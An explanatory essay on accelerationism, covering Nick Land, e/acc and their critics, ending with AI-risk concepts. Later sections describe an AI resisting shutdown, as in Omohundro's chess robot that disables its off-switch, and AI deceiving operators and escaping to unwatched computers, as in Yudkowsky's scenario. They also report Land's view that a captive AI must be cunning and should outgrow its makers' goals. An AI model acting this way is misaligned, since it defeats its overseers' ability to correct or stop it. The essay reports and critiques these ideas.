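# Accelerationism and the case for restraint: Nick Land, his successors and their critics

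## What accelerationism means and where it came from

Accelerationism is the view that people should intensify the technological and economic dynamics of modern capitalism, or that nobody can restrain them. It grew out of European philosophy, took shape on blogs in the late 2000s, and since about 2022 has attracted American technologists and investors, who apply it mainly to artificial intelligence. Its most radical theorist is the English philosopher Nick Land, who holds that capitalism and AI are one runaway process and that humans will not stay in charge of it. Restraint, the opposite policy, means deliberately slowing, pausing, forbidding or setting conditions on a technology because of what it might do. Its defenders include philosophers of precaution and AI researchers who want development to wait until someone can show that it is safe.

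Andy Beckett's long Guardian article of May 2017, which brought the word "accelerationism" to a general readership, said that accelerationists may want technology and capitalism sped up either because they think it "the best way forward for humanity" or because they see "no alternative". Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast* (2023), a history of the movement by a sympathetic blogger, quotes the passage and complains that Beckett conflated the movement's conflicting views. The first reason is a recommendation that depends on judging the outcome worth having, while the second is a prediction about what governments, firms and voters are able to do, which is true or false whatever anyone wants.

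Neither claim implies the other. Someone can think AI development is unstoppable and dread it, or want it faster because regulators might succeed in stopping it. People who campaign for acceleration presumably believe that regulators might succeed, since otherwise they would have no reason to campaign. The two claims don't strictly contradict each other, because an outcome could be certain while its date stays open, but if people can bring the date forward, they can usually delay it too. Defenders of restraint have to answer both claims by showing that slowing a technology is possible and that it would do more good than harm.

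### Marx, Deleuze and Guattari

The idea goes back to Karl Marx, who admired capitalism's productive power as much as he hated its effects. He argued that capitalism builds up industry on a scale no earlier society had managed. In his view, private property helps that growth at first but later holds it back, and an era of revolution begins. The American critic Steven Shaviro, in his introduction to the subject, *No Speed Limit*, finds the origin of accelerationism in this argument. Later writers took up Marx's own summary of it, that "the real barrier of capitalist production is capital itself."

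In an 1848 speech, Marx argued that tariffs preserve the old order, whereas free trade breaks up the old nationalities and drives workers and owners into open conflict. He said he would therefore vote for free trade, because it "hastens the social revolution". His recommendation depends on the prediction that more capitalism now will lead to less of it later. That prediction has not held up well. Shaviro points out that Marx himself attached counteracting factors to every tendency he described, and that crises have tended to renew capitalism instead of ending it. After the collapse of 2008, the American government rescued the large banks, which then returned to the practices that had caused the crisis.

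Accelerationism takes its slogan from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari, which came out of the disappointment that followed the failed French uprising of May 1968. In one passage they ask whether the revolutionary path is to withdraw from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to do, or to go further in the market's own direction and "accelerate the process", a phrase they credited to Nietzsche. They called that direction deterritorialization, meaning the loosening of people, goods and customs from the places and rules that held them. They also thought that capitalism reimposes the constraints it loosens. Williams (2013), in *Escape Velocities*, gives the example of Thatcher and Reagan, who deregulated the economy while preaching Victorian family values.

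Shaviro thinks later readers stretched the passage well beyond what Deleuze and Guattari meant, since it was partly a provocation aimed at Amin. Williams likewise reads them as urging care so that acceleration would not end in total destruction, but Land dropped this caution.

Land's 2017 primer, *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, restates the idea in the language of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms. Negative feedback damps a change. For example, a thermostat turns off the heating when a room gets too warm. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. Land's main example is the loop between commerce and industry, in which sales pay for machinery, machinery makes goods cheaper, and cheaper goods bring more sales. He identifies deterritorialization with positive feedback.

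In these terms, restraint is like trying to fit a governor to an engine that keeps speeding itself up. The analogy is useful, but it doesn't show how strong the feedback is. Positive feedback in real equipment grows only until it reaches a limit. When a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, for example, the howl gets no louder than the amplifier can make it.

### Warwick, and the word itself

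Land and Sadie Plant, a philosopher of technology and feminism, founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) at the University of Warwick in 1995. It was more a loose collective than a research centre. Its members combined the ideas of Deleuze and Guattari with cyberpunk novels, electronic dance music and number mysticism. They also used a lot of amphetamine. The group continued after the university cut ties with it. The cultural critic Mark Fisher and the musician Steve Goodman, who records as Kode9, were both members.

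Earlier revolutionary writers had wanted to push capitalism until it gave way to something else. Land did not want to move beyond capitalism, and in a 1993 essay he recast its history as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence. His record as a forecaster in those years, set out in the magazine Compact, was patchy. In 1995 he told the Guardian that a "really big upheaval" would come in 1996. The CCRU later hoped for something similar from the millennium computer bug. The dotcom crash came instead, followed by social networks on which people used their real names, the opposite of the anonymous swarms the group had looked forward to. But in his 1994 essay "Meltdown", Land had also backed neural networks, which learn from examples, over AI that engineers program from the top down, and today's language models are neural networks.

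Nobody at Warwick called any of this accelerationism. The name came from a critic, Benjamin Noys, who introduced it as "a term I've coined" in a blog post titled *Accelerationism* on 20 October 2008. He added that somebody else might have proposed it without his knowledge. The University of Chichester's *Accelerated Times?*, an account of Noys's research by his own employer, instead dates the coinage to his book *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010). Shaviro and Cunningham (2015), in *A Marxist heresy?*, do the same. Homeland Security Newswire's *Accelerationism and the ‘Post-Labor’ Dystopia* traces the word to Roger Zelazny's novel *Lord of Light* (1967), in which revolutionaries called Accelerationists want to raise their society to a higher level through technology. Beckett wrote that Noys "borrowed" the label, but Noys's caveat in the 2008 post suggests that he was not aware of doing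 so at the time.

Noys meant the word as a criticism. He applied it to French writers of the 1970s, especially Jean-François Lyotard, and summed up their strategy as "the worse the better". On this view, if capitalism produces the forces that will dissolve it, it should be made more extreme. Against them he cited the German critic Walter Benjamin. Marx had called revolutions the locomotives of history, and Benjamin answered that perhaps they are the passengers reaching for the emergency brake. The post that gave accelerationism its name therefore already set acceleration against restraint, though Noys was writing about capitalism rather than dangerous machines.

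### The branches

The people whom the term was meant to criticise soon adopted it. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics", the founding text of left accelerationism. They held that capitalism had come to hold technology back by steering it toward small, profitable ends, and that the left should take over the existing machinery of production, logistics and finance and put it to common use. They called this programme Promethean. Williams accused Land of mistaking speed for acceleration. He argued that society moves fast but always within the same frame of profit-seeking, and that the results so far were "marginally improved consumer gadgetry". That description is less convincing now than it was in 2013, but his argument does not depend on it.

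Land and the left accelerationists fundamentally disagree about whether technological acceleration can be separated from capitalism. In his reply to them, Land argued that it cannot, because whatever consistently feeds acceleration is, by its essence, capital. This makes left accelerationism impossible, but only by definition. If a publicly owned economy produced faster technical progress than a private one, Land would have to call it capital, and Srnicek and Williams could accept the label and keep their programme.

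Land's pro-market form is called right accelerationism. In his primer he also welcomed a younger group of "unconditional" accelerationists, who wanted neither the left nor the right version. The unconditional form is the closest to pure prediction, since it holds that the process doesn't depend on anyone's political programme. Land's own theory also tends towards prediction when he writes that mankind is the "temporary host" of capital and not its master.

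Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is much more optimistic. Two pseudonymous Twitter users, "Beff Jezos" and "Bayeslord", started it in 2022, and its adherents want AI and economic growth to advance as fast as possible because they expect people to benefit. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), a paper hostile to the movement, lists among e/acc's main arguments that intelligence and energy use should drive each other upward in a feedback loop. Land describes a similar loop but disagrees about who benefits. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, e/acc's most prominent sympathizer, has written that the techno-capital machine "works for us", whereas Land thinks it works for itself. The philosopher Vincent Lê, in Aeon's *The no-human future* (2026), accordingly treats e/acc as a misreading of Land.

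Violent white supremacists, including the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019, also use "accelerationism" to mean an unrelated doctrine that calls for attacks to set off racial conflict.

In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) reports that few people on the left still call themselves accelerationists, and he takes the survival of e/acc as a sign of the right-wing form's strength. Noys opposes the whole movement, but Land had noticed the same decline on the left by 2017.

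### Land's career and politics

Land was born in England in 1962, earned a doctorate at Essex with a dissertation on Martin Heidegger, and taught continental philosophy at Warwick. In the late 1990s he resigned and, by Lê's account, suffered a kind of mental breakdown. He later settled in Shanghai, where he re-emerged as a right-wing blogger and in 2012 began publishing *The Dark Enlightenment* in instalments. A much larger audience heard of him in 2025, when the podcaster Conrad Flynn told the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson that Land's ideas were "huge in Silicon Valley" and that people in the industry were using AI to conjure demons. Land told Compact that he had "no idea" how far his influence there reached and that he was not in regular contact with anyone there. Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* notes that Andreessen lists him as a "patron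 saint", and in September 2026 the Argentine news site Infobae profiled him in *Nick Land, filósofo inglés*.

Land's politics are openly anti-democratic. He and Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug, are leading figures of neoreaction, a movement that rejects democracy and equality as ideals. La Verità's *Per salvare l’Occidente, Nick Land vuole rendere realtà la fantascienza* summarises *The Dark Enlightenment*, in which Land presents democracy as a decelerator. He argues that voters reward an ever-larger state, which redistributes wealth and so keeps alive what creative destruction would otherwise clear away. He considers popular sovereignty a lie and likens democratic masses to zombies. In his account, the system is protected by the Cathedral, Yarvin's term for universities, media and officials acting as one progressive authority. Infobae reports that Land wants to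 replace democracy with small high-technology city-states under chief executives with absolute power. Residents would have no vote, and the neoreactionary remedy for bad government is to leave.

Critics also accuse Land of racism, and some of their grounds are in the book. He contrasts Shanghai and Singapore with American city centres, which he describes as full of drugs and crime after violence drove the "sane people" to the suburbs. He also objects to the moral ban on discrimination because it stops capitalism from destroying what he thinks it should destroy. In an American setting, it is hard to read these claims as anything but an argument about race. Noys says Land embodies reactionary accelerationism, which he sees as a "politics of caste, selection, and annihilation".

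This matters more to the recommendation than to the prediction that machines will escape human control, which could be true whoever makes it. Land opposes democracy because he thinks it slows acceleration, so a reader who does not already value acceleration above self-government has no reason to agree. Events have not followed his political forecasts. In 2013 he wrote that his cause was "depoliticization", yet factions much like the neoreactionaries of that period have since come close to power in Washington through an election. He told Compact that this was "a shock" and that he was rethinking his position.

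### Four terms from the AI debate

The present dispute relies on a few terms from philosophers and AI researchers. Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds humans in practically all intellectual work. Designing AI is intellectual work, so a superintelligence could help build a better successor, which could then build a better one. People who expect this positive feedback to run away speak of a technological singularity, a point past which human forecasts are of little use.

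Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers or users intend. This is easy with a thermostat, because an engineer sets the target directly. Developers of a large neural network adjust it by training on examples and cannot write its goals line by line. They can see that it behaves well in tests, but more than one underlying goal could produce that behaviour. A system whose goals differ from the intended ones is misaligned.

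Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss includes futures in which people survive but can never again decide what happens to them.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks public arguments about AI into numbered premises, shows how these terms fit together in the case made by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pessimistic writer on AI risk. He argues that developers train AI systems on computers connected to the internet, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could exploit flaws in both security systems and the people who run them. A misaligned AI could therefore deceive its operators, move to computers that nobody watches closely, and improve itself there until it could kill everyone. Andreessen objects that such arguments make no testable claims and contradict themselves.

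He is only partly right on the first count. Whether training computers are online and whether their defences have holes are questions of fact. But nobody can safely test the last step, from escape to extinction, beforehand, and most of the disagreement is about that step. Land belongs to neither camp, because he expects humans to lose control, as Yudkowsky does, but doesn't want to slow the machines down any more than Andreessen does.

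## Land's argument that technology drives itself

Land thinks people already have less control of technology than they suppose. He has argued this for more than thirty years without setting it out step by step, so a reader has to assemble the argument from four texts. The earliest is *Machinic Desire*, a 1993 essay reprinted in his collected writings, *Fanged Noumena* (2011). The best known is *Meltdown*, which he read out at the Virtual Futures conference in 1994. *Teleoplexy*, published in 2014 in Mackay and Avanessian's anthology *#ACCELERATE#*, is much drier and consists of twenty-one numbered paragraphs on capital, prices and time. The last is the 2017 primer.

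The early texts read like cyberpunk fiction and the later ones like notes for a treatise, but roughly the same argument runs through all of them:

1. Modern society is a positive feedback loop between commerce and technology.
2. This loop already behaves as an intelligence.
3. Politics and morality act as its brakes.
4. The loop moves faster than people can deliberate.
5. So nobody is in a position to decide whether to accelerate.

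Land's word for the loop is technocapital, by which he means markets and machines taken as a single self-improving process.

### The loop between commerce and technology

Suppose a room is four degrees too warm, and a thermostat removes half of the excess every ten minutes. The excess falls to two degrees, then one, then half a degree. Now suppose a manufacturer puts its profits into better machines, and each round of investment raises its output by a tenth. Output is about 2.6 times its original level after ten rounds and about 117 times after fifty. In both cases, if each round multiplies a quantity x by a factor g, the quantity after n rounds is x·gⁿ. It shrinks towards zero if g is below one and keeps growing if g is above one.

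Premise (1) amounts to the claim that g has been above one for modern society as a whole since about 1500, when, according to *Meltdown*, Renaissance rationality and ocean navigation combined with trade. In *Teleoplexy*, Land takes the mechanism from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who pointed out that production grows by roundabout means. A fisherman who stops fishing for a week to make a net goes hungry now and catches more later. His week's work is economic, because he gives up fish, and also technical, because he makes a net. Land infers that technology and economics are barely distinct once capitalism has taken off. But the example fits any society that saves, including one where planners order the saving, so it doesn't by itself show that the loop needs markets.

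Nothing physical can grow like this for ever. At 3 per cent a year, a quantity grows about nineteenfold in a century and about seven trillionfold in a thousand years, and no economy that uses energy and metal could grow that much on one planet. Tuomas (2022), in *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, a Lithuanian study of Land's idea of capital, points to a nearer limit, the climate crisis, and argues that Land overlooks or ignores this side of acceleration. Land did acknowledge in *Teleoplexy* that research might "disconfirm" the runaway acceleration he expects, and that a negative result, fully worked out, would give us an adequate ecological theory of the Anthropocene, the age in which humans reshape the planet.

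But critics need to show that the ceiling is close, because the loop only has to grow until machines can run it without people. A ceiling beyond that point would do little to weaken Land's argument, since it would come too late to keep people in charge.

A shortage of customers might slow the loop Land describes. In his account, sales pay for machinery, and machinery replaces paid labour. Workers who lose their wages buy less, so the loop contains some negative feedback. Firms could sell to one another instead, as chipmakers sell to data centres, and capital would then depend less on human customers, which is close to what Land predicts. But somebody would still have to expect a return on the last purchase in the chain.

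Other critics think the loop has already slowed. Alex Williams argued in e-flux that the innovation Land relied on had run out. Hutnyk (2016), in *add to ch 2*, a blog post about Noys's book *Malign Velocities*, calls the talk of speed transparent hype at a time when capital accumulation is stagnant. Both wrote before large language models, and the pace of AI since then counts against them. But it doesn't prove Land right, because his premise is about the whole economy, and one industry can advance quickly while growth is slow everywhere else.

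### Whether a market can think

Economists have long described prices as a way of pooling knowledge that no single person has. When a bad harvest in Brazil raises the price of coffee, people in Oslo buy less of it even if they never heard about the harvest. Land builds on this idea in *Teleoplexy* and adds that financial prices also reflect expectations about the future. A share is worth what buyers think the company will earn, so these expectations affect where money goes now. He coined "teleoplexy" for the way capital intensifies itself through such mechanisms, and he calls it "indistinguishable from intelligence". He thinks that if the system ever became self-aware, it would find the prices that drew money into automation, self-replication and self-improvement as fast as possible, and that this would end in an intelligence explosion. In a 2017 interview that Tuomas quotes, Land went further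 and said that capitalism and artificial intelligence are the same process.

This is a useful corrective to the idea that somebody is steering the economy. Biologists use the word teleonomy for things that look purposeful though nobody designed them, such as an eye, and Land says teleoplexy is purposeful in at least this sense. Natural selection solves problems without a mind, so it isn't absurd to say that markets do too. But this claim predicts very little, since an economist who thinks of prices only as pooled information expects the coffee drinkers to do the same thing.

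The word "intelligence" matters once Land infers that capital has its own purpose, to grow, separate from those of the people who buy and sell. Prices are poor evidence of such a purpose. They rise and fall with what buyers want, the buyers want incompatible things, and most of them are still buying for people. Land answers in *Meltdown* that capital keeps its human features only as "a symptom of underdevelopment". That is a forecast, so he can't use it as evidence that capital already has a purpose of its own.

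Land acknowledges that accelerationism must eventually measure teleoplexy "or disintegrate trying". He lists the obstacles: prices are relative to one another, they contain guesses about things that don't exist yet, and governments manipulate the money they are quoted in. He names several things that should rise with teleoplexy, including complexity, connectivity and efficiency, but he proposes no unit of measurement.

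As Epoch Magazine points out, Land increasingly treats the empires, banks and courts of history as surface effects of the loop underneath. In Public Seminar's *The Drone of Minerva* (2014), the media theorist McKenzie Wark writes that Jean-Paul Sartre had largely refuted Land in advance, in his *Critique of Dialectical Reason*. Sartre gives a less exotic explanation of why the economy feels like an outside force: people's past work hardens into machines and institutions that then constrain them. In a traffic jam, for example, every driver chose to set out and nobody wanted the jam, but it holds all of them up, and nobody would call it an agent. This kind of account explains how a system can escape anyone's intentions without having intentions of its own. Land needs evidence that would distinguish his account from Sartre's, and he hasn't offered any.

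### The invasion from the future

The point about share prices also suggests the easiest way to read Land's strangest claim. In *Machinic Desire* he writes that the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence, which has to assemble itself "entirely from its enemy's resources". This is fairly sensible as a metaphor. Investors fund a machine that doesn't exist yet because they expect it to be profitable, and their money helps to create it. The enemy's resources are our savings, our laboratories and our engineers' working hours. Triple Ampersand (2025) stresses that Land pictures the invasion as infiltration and contagion. Everybody involved has an ordinary reason for taking part, such as a salary.

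In *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, d'Ancona reads Land as literally claiming retro-causality, in which later events help to cause earlier ones, and Land's texts support this reading. *Meltdown* refers to "the influence of the future upon its past", and Land insists in it that he isn't talking about hope or prophecy. He reaches this position through Immanuel Kant, who held that time is part of how human minds order experience, not a property of things in themselves. Land calls whatever lies beyond human experience the Outside, and he thinks it need not follow our order of before and after.

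Kant drew nearly the opposite lesson. If we can't know things in themselves, we can't know that they are heading anywhere, let alone that they are sending us an artificial intelligence. Ordinary expectation also explains the facts better than influence from the future does, because expectations can be wrong. In the late 1990s, investors put money into internet companies whose profits never came. Belief about the future explains those failures as well as it explains the successes, but profits that never existed could not have influenced the investors.

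Hyperstition, the term Land and the CCRU used for "fictions that make themselves real", has the same two readings. In the everyday version, a rumour that a bank is about to fail leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. One of Land's examples is hype, which raises money for a product on the strength of what it will be later; *On Nick Land* (Wark, 2017) includes the passage. The group also practised hyperstition as a literary method. *Hyperstition Myth Science Cyclops* reproduces a definition from the group's website, under which writers are to credit their discoveries and theories to invented agents. Land credited a theory of cosmic trauma to an invented Professor Barker.

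In the stronger version, as Compact explains it, the fictions can come true because they are already signals from the future. Land still talks this way. When the guest on Carlson's programme suggested that Land's ideas had shaped Silicon Valley, Land replied that the influence ran the other way and said "that stuff is coming back to us."

The everyday version of hyperstition is true, but it supports Land's argument less than he thinks. A self-fulfilling story works through the people who believe it, and it stops working if they stop believing. Some forecasts also prevent what they predict. The CCRU hoped that the millennium bug would disrupt the calendar, but programmers who took the warnings seriously repaired the software in time. A confident prediction that governments will agree to limit a technology could also be a hyperstition.

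### From the human security system to the Cathedral

Land uses the term "human security system" for everything that holds technocapital back. In *Meltdown* this includes governments large and small, the self, the family, the community and the nation. He borrows the novelist William Gibson's "Turing cops", who police machines that get too clever, and he expects AI to arrive as somebody's property, restrained by rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, so that it will have "to be cunning from the start". Land sees this as how any captive would behave. AI safety researchers also worry that a restricted system might learn to hide what it is doing, but they treat this as a reason to be careful. *Machinic Desire* describes desire itself breaking down politics and tradition on its way to "zero control".

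*Teleoplexy* makes the point more soberly. Explosions are dangerous to anyone nearby, so modern governments will spend their time trying to control one, usually under the name of "regulation". This restraint also shapes how people think. Anyone who asks "Which kind of future do we want?" has already assumed that people alive now should choose the ends and that technology should supply the means. Land rejects this assumption, for reasons that depend on his view of what an intelligence should want.

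The problem with premise (3) is that the institutions that restrain technology are often the same ones that drive it. Wark observes that the internet, which Land expected to dissolve established authority, was built by the universities and public bodies he later called the Cathedral. Courts that enforce contracts and states that pay for research also do much to accelerate technology. Land partly concedes this in *Meltdown*, where he describes deregulation and the state racing each other into cyberspace.

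Wark asks more broadly whether the system Land describes is still capitalism. Perhaps a newer ruling class now lives off information that other people create, and its property rights hold back those people's experiments. Land came close to this idea when he described AI as property in chains, but Wark complains that he never pursued it. If ownership can slow technology down, then "technocapital" combines techniques with the legal right to profit from them, and the two might be separable. Noys makes a related complaint when he calls Land's position "Deleuzian Thatcherism", because its talk of machinic revolution ends in submission to the market. 3:AM Magazine's review of Noys's book summarizes the programme as increasing marketization, in opposition to socialist regulation, so that society collapses from within.

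In the 1990s Land had written as though the human security system was about to collapse. By 2013 he thought the forces holding industry back were winning. The novelist Charlie Stross had joked that accelerationists and neoreactionaries were both "Trotskyite singularitarians for Monarchism", and Land replied in *Re-accelerationism* that neoreaction is "Accelerationism with a flat tire." He described an "ever more perfectly weighted decelerator" that drained momentum from industry and called the result progress. He used Yarvin's name for it, the Cathedral.

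In the growth formula, if the loop grows by 10 per cent a round and the brakes take off 5 percentage points, they only delay the doubling, from about seven rounds to about fourteen. If they take off the full 10, g is exactly one and the loop never doubles. When he wrote *Meltdown*, Land thought he was in the first situation, but by 2013 he feared he was in the second.

Land expected the Cathedral's braking to resemble what engineers call "hunting", in which a control system repeatedly overshoots and overcorrects, as a heating system does when its thermometer responds slowly. He predicted that these swings would sometimes be bad enough to crash the system and restart it, but he warned his allies not to look forward to a crash, because he thought only growth could break the Cathedral's control.

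An anonymous writer who reproduces the post on a personal wiki accepts most of this but draws a different conclusion. The writer argues that the nationalist right is as much a brake on change as progressives are, because expelling migrants, bringing back factory jobs and restoring traditional roles for women are also attempts to make a changing society familiar again. The writer thinks the human security system has turned out to be "a shockingly effective brake" and that the machine is losing. On this view, faith in an inevitable meltdown looks like one more "secular religion". The criticism is more damaging than most because the writer wants the meltdown.

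By 2017 Land had reversed himself again. In the primer he writes that the basic phenomenon "appears to be a brake failure", which is almost the opposite of what he wrote in the post four years earlier. He may have changed his view in response to events, but he doesn't say which ones.

### The time left to decide

Premise (4) is central to the primer. Land argues that people assume they will always have about as much time to think as they used to, but that this time is shrinking. In his view, a society that has just begun to discuss acceleration is "just in time to be too late".

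Suppose a capability doubles every four months, and a law to govern it takes two years to draft, debate and bring into force. By the time the law takes effect, the capability will have doubled six times, to 64 times what it was when drafting began. If legislators then start again, the capability will grow by another factor of 64 before the next law takes effect. A legislature that worked twice as fast would reduce the factor to eight, but its laws would still lag behind the capability.

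The sum works only if a law has to track the quantity that is doubling, and many laws don't. A rule that nobody may sell a drug before it passes a trial applies to the thousandth drug as well as to the first. Managers of stock exchanges decide beforehand, in calm conditions, how far prices must fall before trading halts, and a machine carries out that decision at the speed of the market. A regulator can also work on something slower than the capability itself, such as the construction of power stations. But people who write rules in advance need to know roughly what they are regulating, and a technology that changes in kind every few years will make some of those rules useless.

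So premise (4) is often true and always worrying, but (5) doesn't follow from it, because even a late or bad decision can have effects. Land concedes this in *Teleoplexy*, his most careful text. He allows that states, corporations or intelligence agencies might bend the process, and that it is "quite conceivable" that on some paths the singularity "would be aborted", perhaps in the name of a friendly AI. He adds that left accelerationists might capture a state for this purpose. Given that concession, whether anyone can slow AI development is a question about particular governments and companies, to be answered from their record.

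Land's own advocacy is also hard to reconcile with his argument. *Re-accelerationism* calls escape into the runaway "the guiding objective", which makes him a campaigner, and campaigning makes sense only if the outcome is open. His best defence is to give up recommending anything. The primer describes accelerationism as merely capitalism becoming aware of itself, and says that its colder variants tend to laugh when people announce that something must be done. This position is consistent, but it leaves him with no argument against restraint.

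### Whether anything could refute it

Land's theory gives no guidance about what will happen when people try to restrain technology, because it fits each outcome equally well. If regulators stopped a dangerous technology, their success would show the Cathedral at work, since Land defines the Cathedral by its function, as whatever it would take to prevent the singularity. If they failed, that would confirm the runaway. If they panicked and did nothing, that would fit too, because according to the primer, being rushed into paralysis "is the phenomenon". Even criticism of the process counts as part of it.

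*Teleoplexy* is better in this respect because Land admits that the evidence could go against him. But he sets no test that his theory could fail by a given date, and he concludes that only the process itself could fully understand the process. This conclusion protects him from almost any critic, but it also removes his own grounds for confidence, since he is no better placed to understand the process than they are.

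Noys thinks the underlying mistake is religious. In Eurozine's *Apocalypse, Tendency, Crisis* he criticises the remains of "a religious model of providence", the belief that history must be on one's side. His immediate targets were on the left, among them the Italian theorist Franco Berardi, but the description fits Land very well, and Land no longer resists it. He now explains his position through providence and Adam Smith's invisible hand, with the devil doing God's work, and has said that anyone who thinks God's plan could go off course has a heretical idea of God. Compact concludes that Land holds the same faith he held thirty years ago and has changed only the language he uses for it. That may satisfy a believer, but it doesn't answer Noys's objection for people who don't share the faith.

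### His record as a forecaster

Land once gave dates. *Meltdown* lists a series of thresholds: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010, 2011. The first gap is 256 years and each later gap is half the one before, so however many thresholds he added, the gaps could never total more than 256 + 128 + 64 + … = 512 years, which puts the limit at 2012. This is a much stronger claim than premise (1), because a quantity that doubles at regular intervals never reaches infinity, while here the intervals shrink to nothing by a fixed year. Land wrote that the thresholds followed a "logistic curve", but he presumably didn't mean the standard mathematical one, which is S-shaped and levels off.

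Land added below the dates, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." The series ran out in 2012, the year he began publishing *The Dark Enlightenment*.

The series probably also explains why he told the Guardian to expect an upheaval in 1996, from a convergence of computers, broadcasting and telecommunications. Something like that convergence happened over the next fifteen years, as people came to watch television on their phones, but no particular year brought an upheaval. In a 1994 BBC documentary he said that societies, companies and computers were all moving away from central command towards flat networks. He was right about computers in one important respect but mostly wrong about companies.

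Land was right about neural networks. In *Meltdown* he welcomed them as AI whose behaviour nobody could predict, and he told Compact that they have now "completely replaced top-down AI" and that nobody knows what is going on inside a large language model. This was a good technical bet, and few philosophers were making it in 1994, but computer scientists had been arguing about it for years, so he chose the winning side of an existing dispute. The success of neural networks also shows only that machines learn some things better than engineers can program them. It doesn't show that capital has a will, and a handful of large companies now decide which of the biggest networks to train.

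Tuomas notes that in the mid-1990s Land also expected artificial intelligence to overtake biological intelligence within a few decades, a deadline that falls roughly now. The forecast looked eccentric at the time but no longer does, although whether it has come true depends on what counts as overtaking.

Land's admirers emphasise one sentence above all, "Neo-China arrives from the future." The podcast Other Life compared it with the data and judged it "surprisingly prescient", but doubted that China will necessarily remain the place where the future arrives first. China's rise does support Land. But he also made a more specific claim in *Meltdown*, that top-down direction was dissolving in the Special Economic Zones, where the Chinese government first allowed markets. China grew under a ruling party that kept its power to direct the economy. By 2010 Land himself was apparently giving the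 planners some of the credit, as Wark finds him praising China's "wisest leaders" in a guidebook to the Shanghai World Expo.

He also predicted that universities would collapse and be taken over from below. They still exist, though Wark concedes that the internet has eroded much of their authority.

On the whole, Land's loose forecasts have done well and his dated ones have failed, as such forecasts usually do. He has been frank about his latest failure, which concerns politics since Donald Trump's return to office. "This isn't the near future that I was seeing," he told Compact, adding that he couldn't pretend to any "prophetic vindication" in it. He is far more satisfied with the way AI has gone. But in his theory politics is what slows technology down, so his misjudgment of politics gives him less reason to be confident about how fast technology will advance.

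## Land's argument that intelligence should choose its own goals

Even if Land is right that people will lose control of their machines, that alone is no reason to welcome it. He welcomes it because he thinks that a sufficiently intelligent machine will outgrow whatever goal its makers give it, and that it should. He developed this view in the 2010s on his blog, Xenosystems, arguing against researchers who feared that a machine might become far cleverer than any human and still pursue a worthless goal.

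### Any intelligence, almost any goal

That fear starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake.

He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His best-known example is a machine whose only final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. It might be brilliant at chemistry, finance and persuasion, and it would use all of them to get more paperclips. He also imagines machines whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculate the decimals of pi.

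Bostrom concedes that a very simple mind may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and that a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also about which minds are possible, not which are easy to build. He suspects that engineers would find it easier to make a paperclip maximizer than a machine with anything like human values.

Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent machine could still pursue a goal like making paperclips, though many people's first reaction is that it would notice the goal is pointless. David Hume gave the classic reason to doubt that reaction, which is that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom finds Hume's view helpful but doesn't rely on it. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony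 next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, even if there are objective moral facts that every fully rational being would act on, a machine could be unable to grasp them and still be superb at achieving its goals.

The thesis is hard to refute partly because Bostrom's definition of intelligence leaves out any insight into which ends are worth having. That definition is reasonable for someone who wants to predict what a powerful machine will do. Land means more by "intelligence", and some of their disagreement comes from this difference.

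### The basic AI drives

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that much of a machine's behaviour is predictable even if its goal could be almost anything, because a few aims serve almost every goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he called these aims drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He explained them with the example of a chess-playing robot in a talk to AI researchers, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

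The robot's goal is to win games of chess. If somebody turns it off, it wins no more games, so it has a reason to stop them even if it doesn't fear death or value its own existence. Suppose it would win a million more games if left on, and there is a one-in-ten chance that its owner will switch it off tomorrow. Disabling the switch would then gain it 100,000 games on average.

A chess-playing robot also has a reason to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because more computers would help it play better, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid harming others to get them. It also has a reason to improve its own software, since a better algorithm would raise its performance for as long as it exists. Omohundro doubted that engineers could prevent this by forbidding it, because a clever machine would look for a way around the ban, for instance by building a second machine to do the forbidden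 work.

Self-improvement also gives the robot a reason to make its preferences consistent. Omohundro's example is a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could keep driving from one city to the next, spending fuel only to end up back where he started. Other agents could also make money from him. A theorem in economics shows that an agent avoids this kind of loss only if it acts as though it were maximizing a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number based on how desirable it is. Omohundro expected self-improving machines to move towards acting this way.

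Finally, the robot has a reason to protect its goal. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to burn them. The agent would then work against what it now wants, so it should resist the change. He allows exceptions, such as an agent that adopts a taste for revenge to deter its enemies.

Bostrom made a similar point in his "instrumental convergence" thesis, though he disliked the word "drive" because people file tax returns without having a drive to do so. He combined this thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which implies that a more intelligent machine won't automatically be kinder. Instrumental convergence adds that a harmless-sounding goal can't be relied on to keep the machine harmless. For example, a machine that calculates pi can always use more computers, and people are both a possible threat to it and a source of matter.

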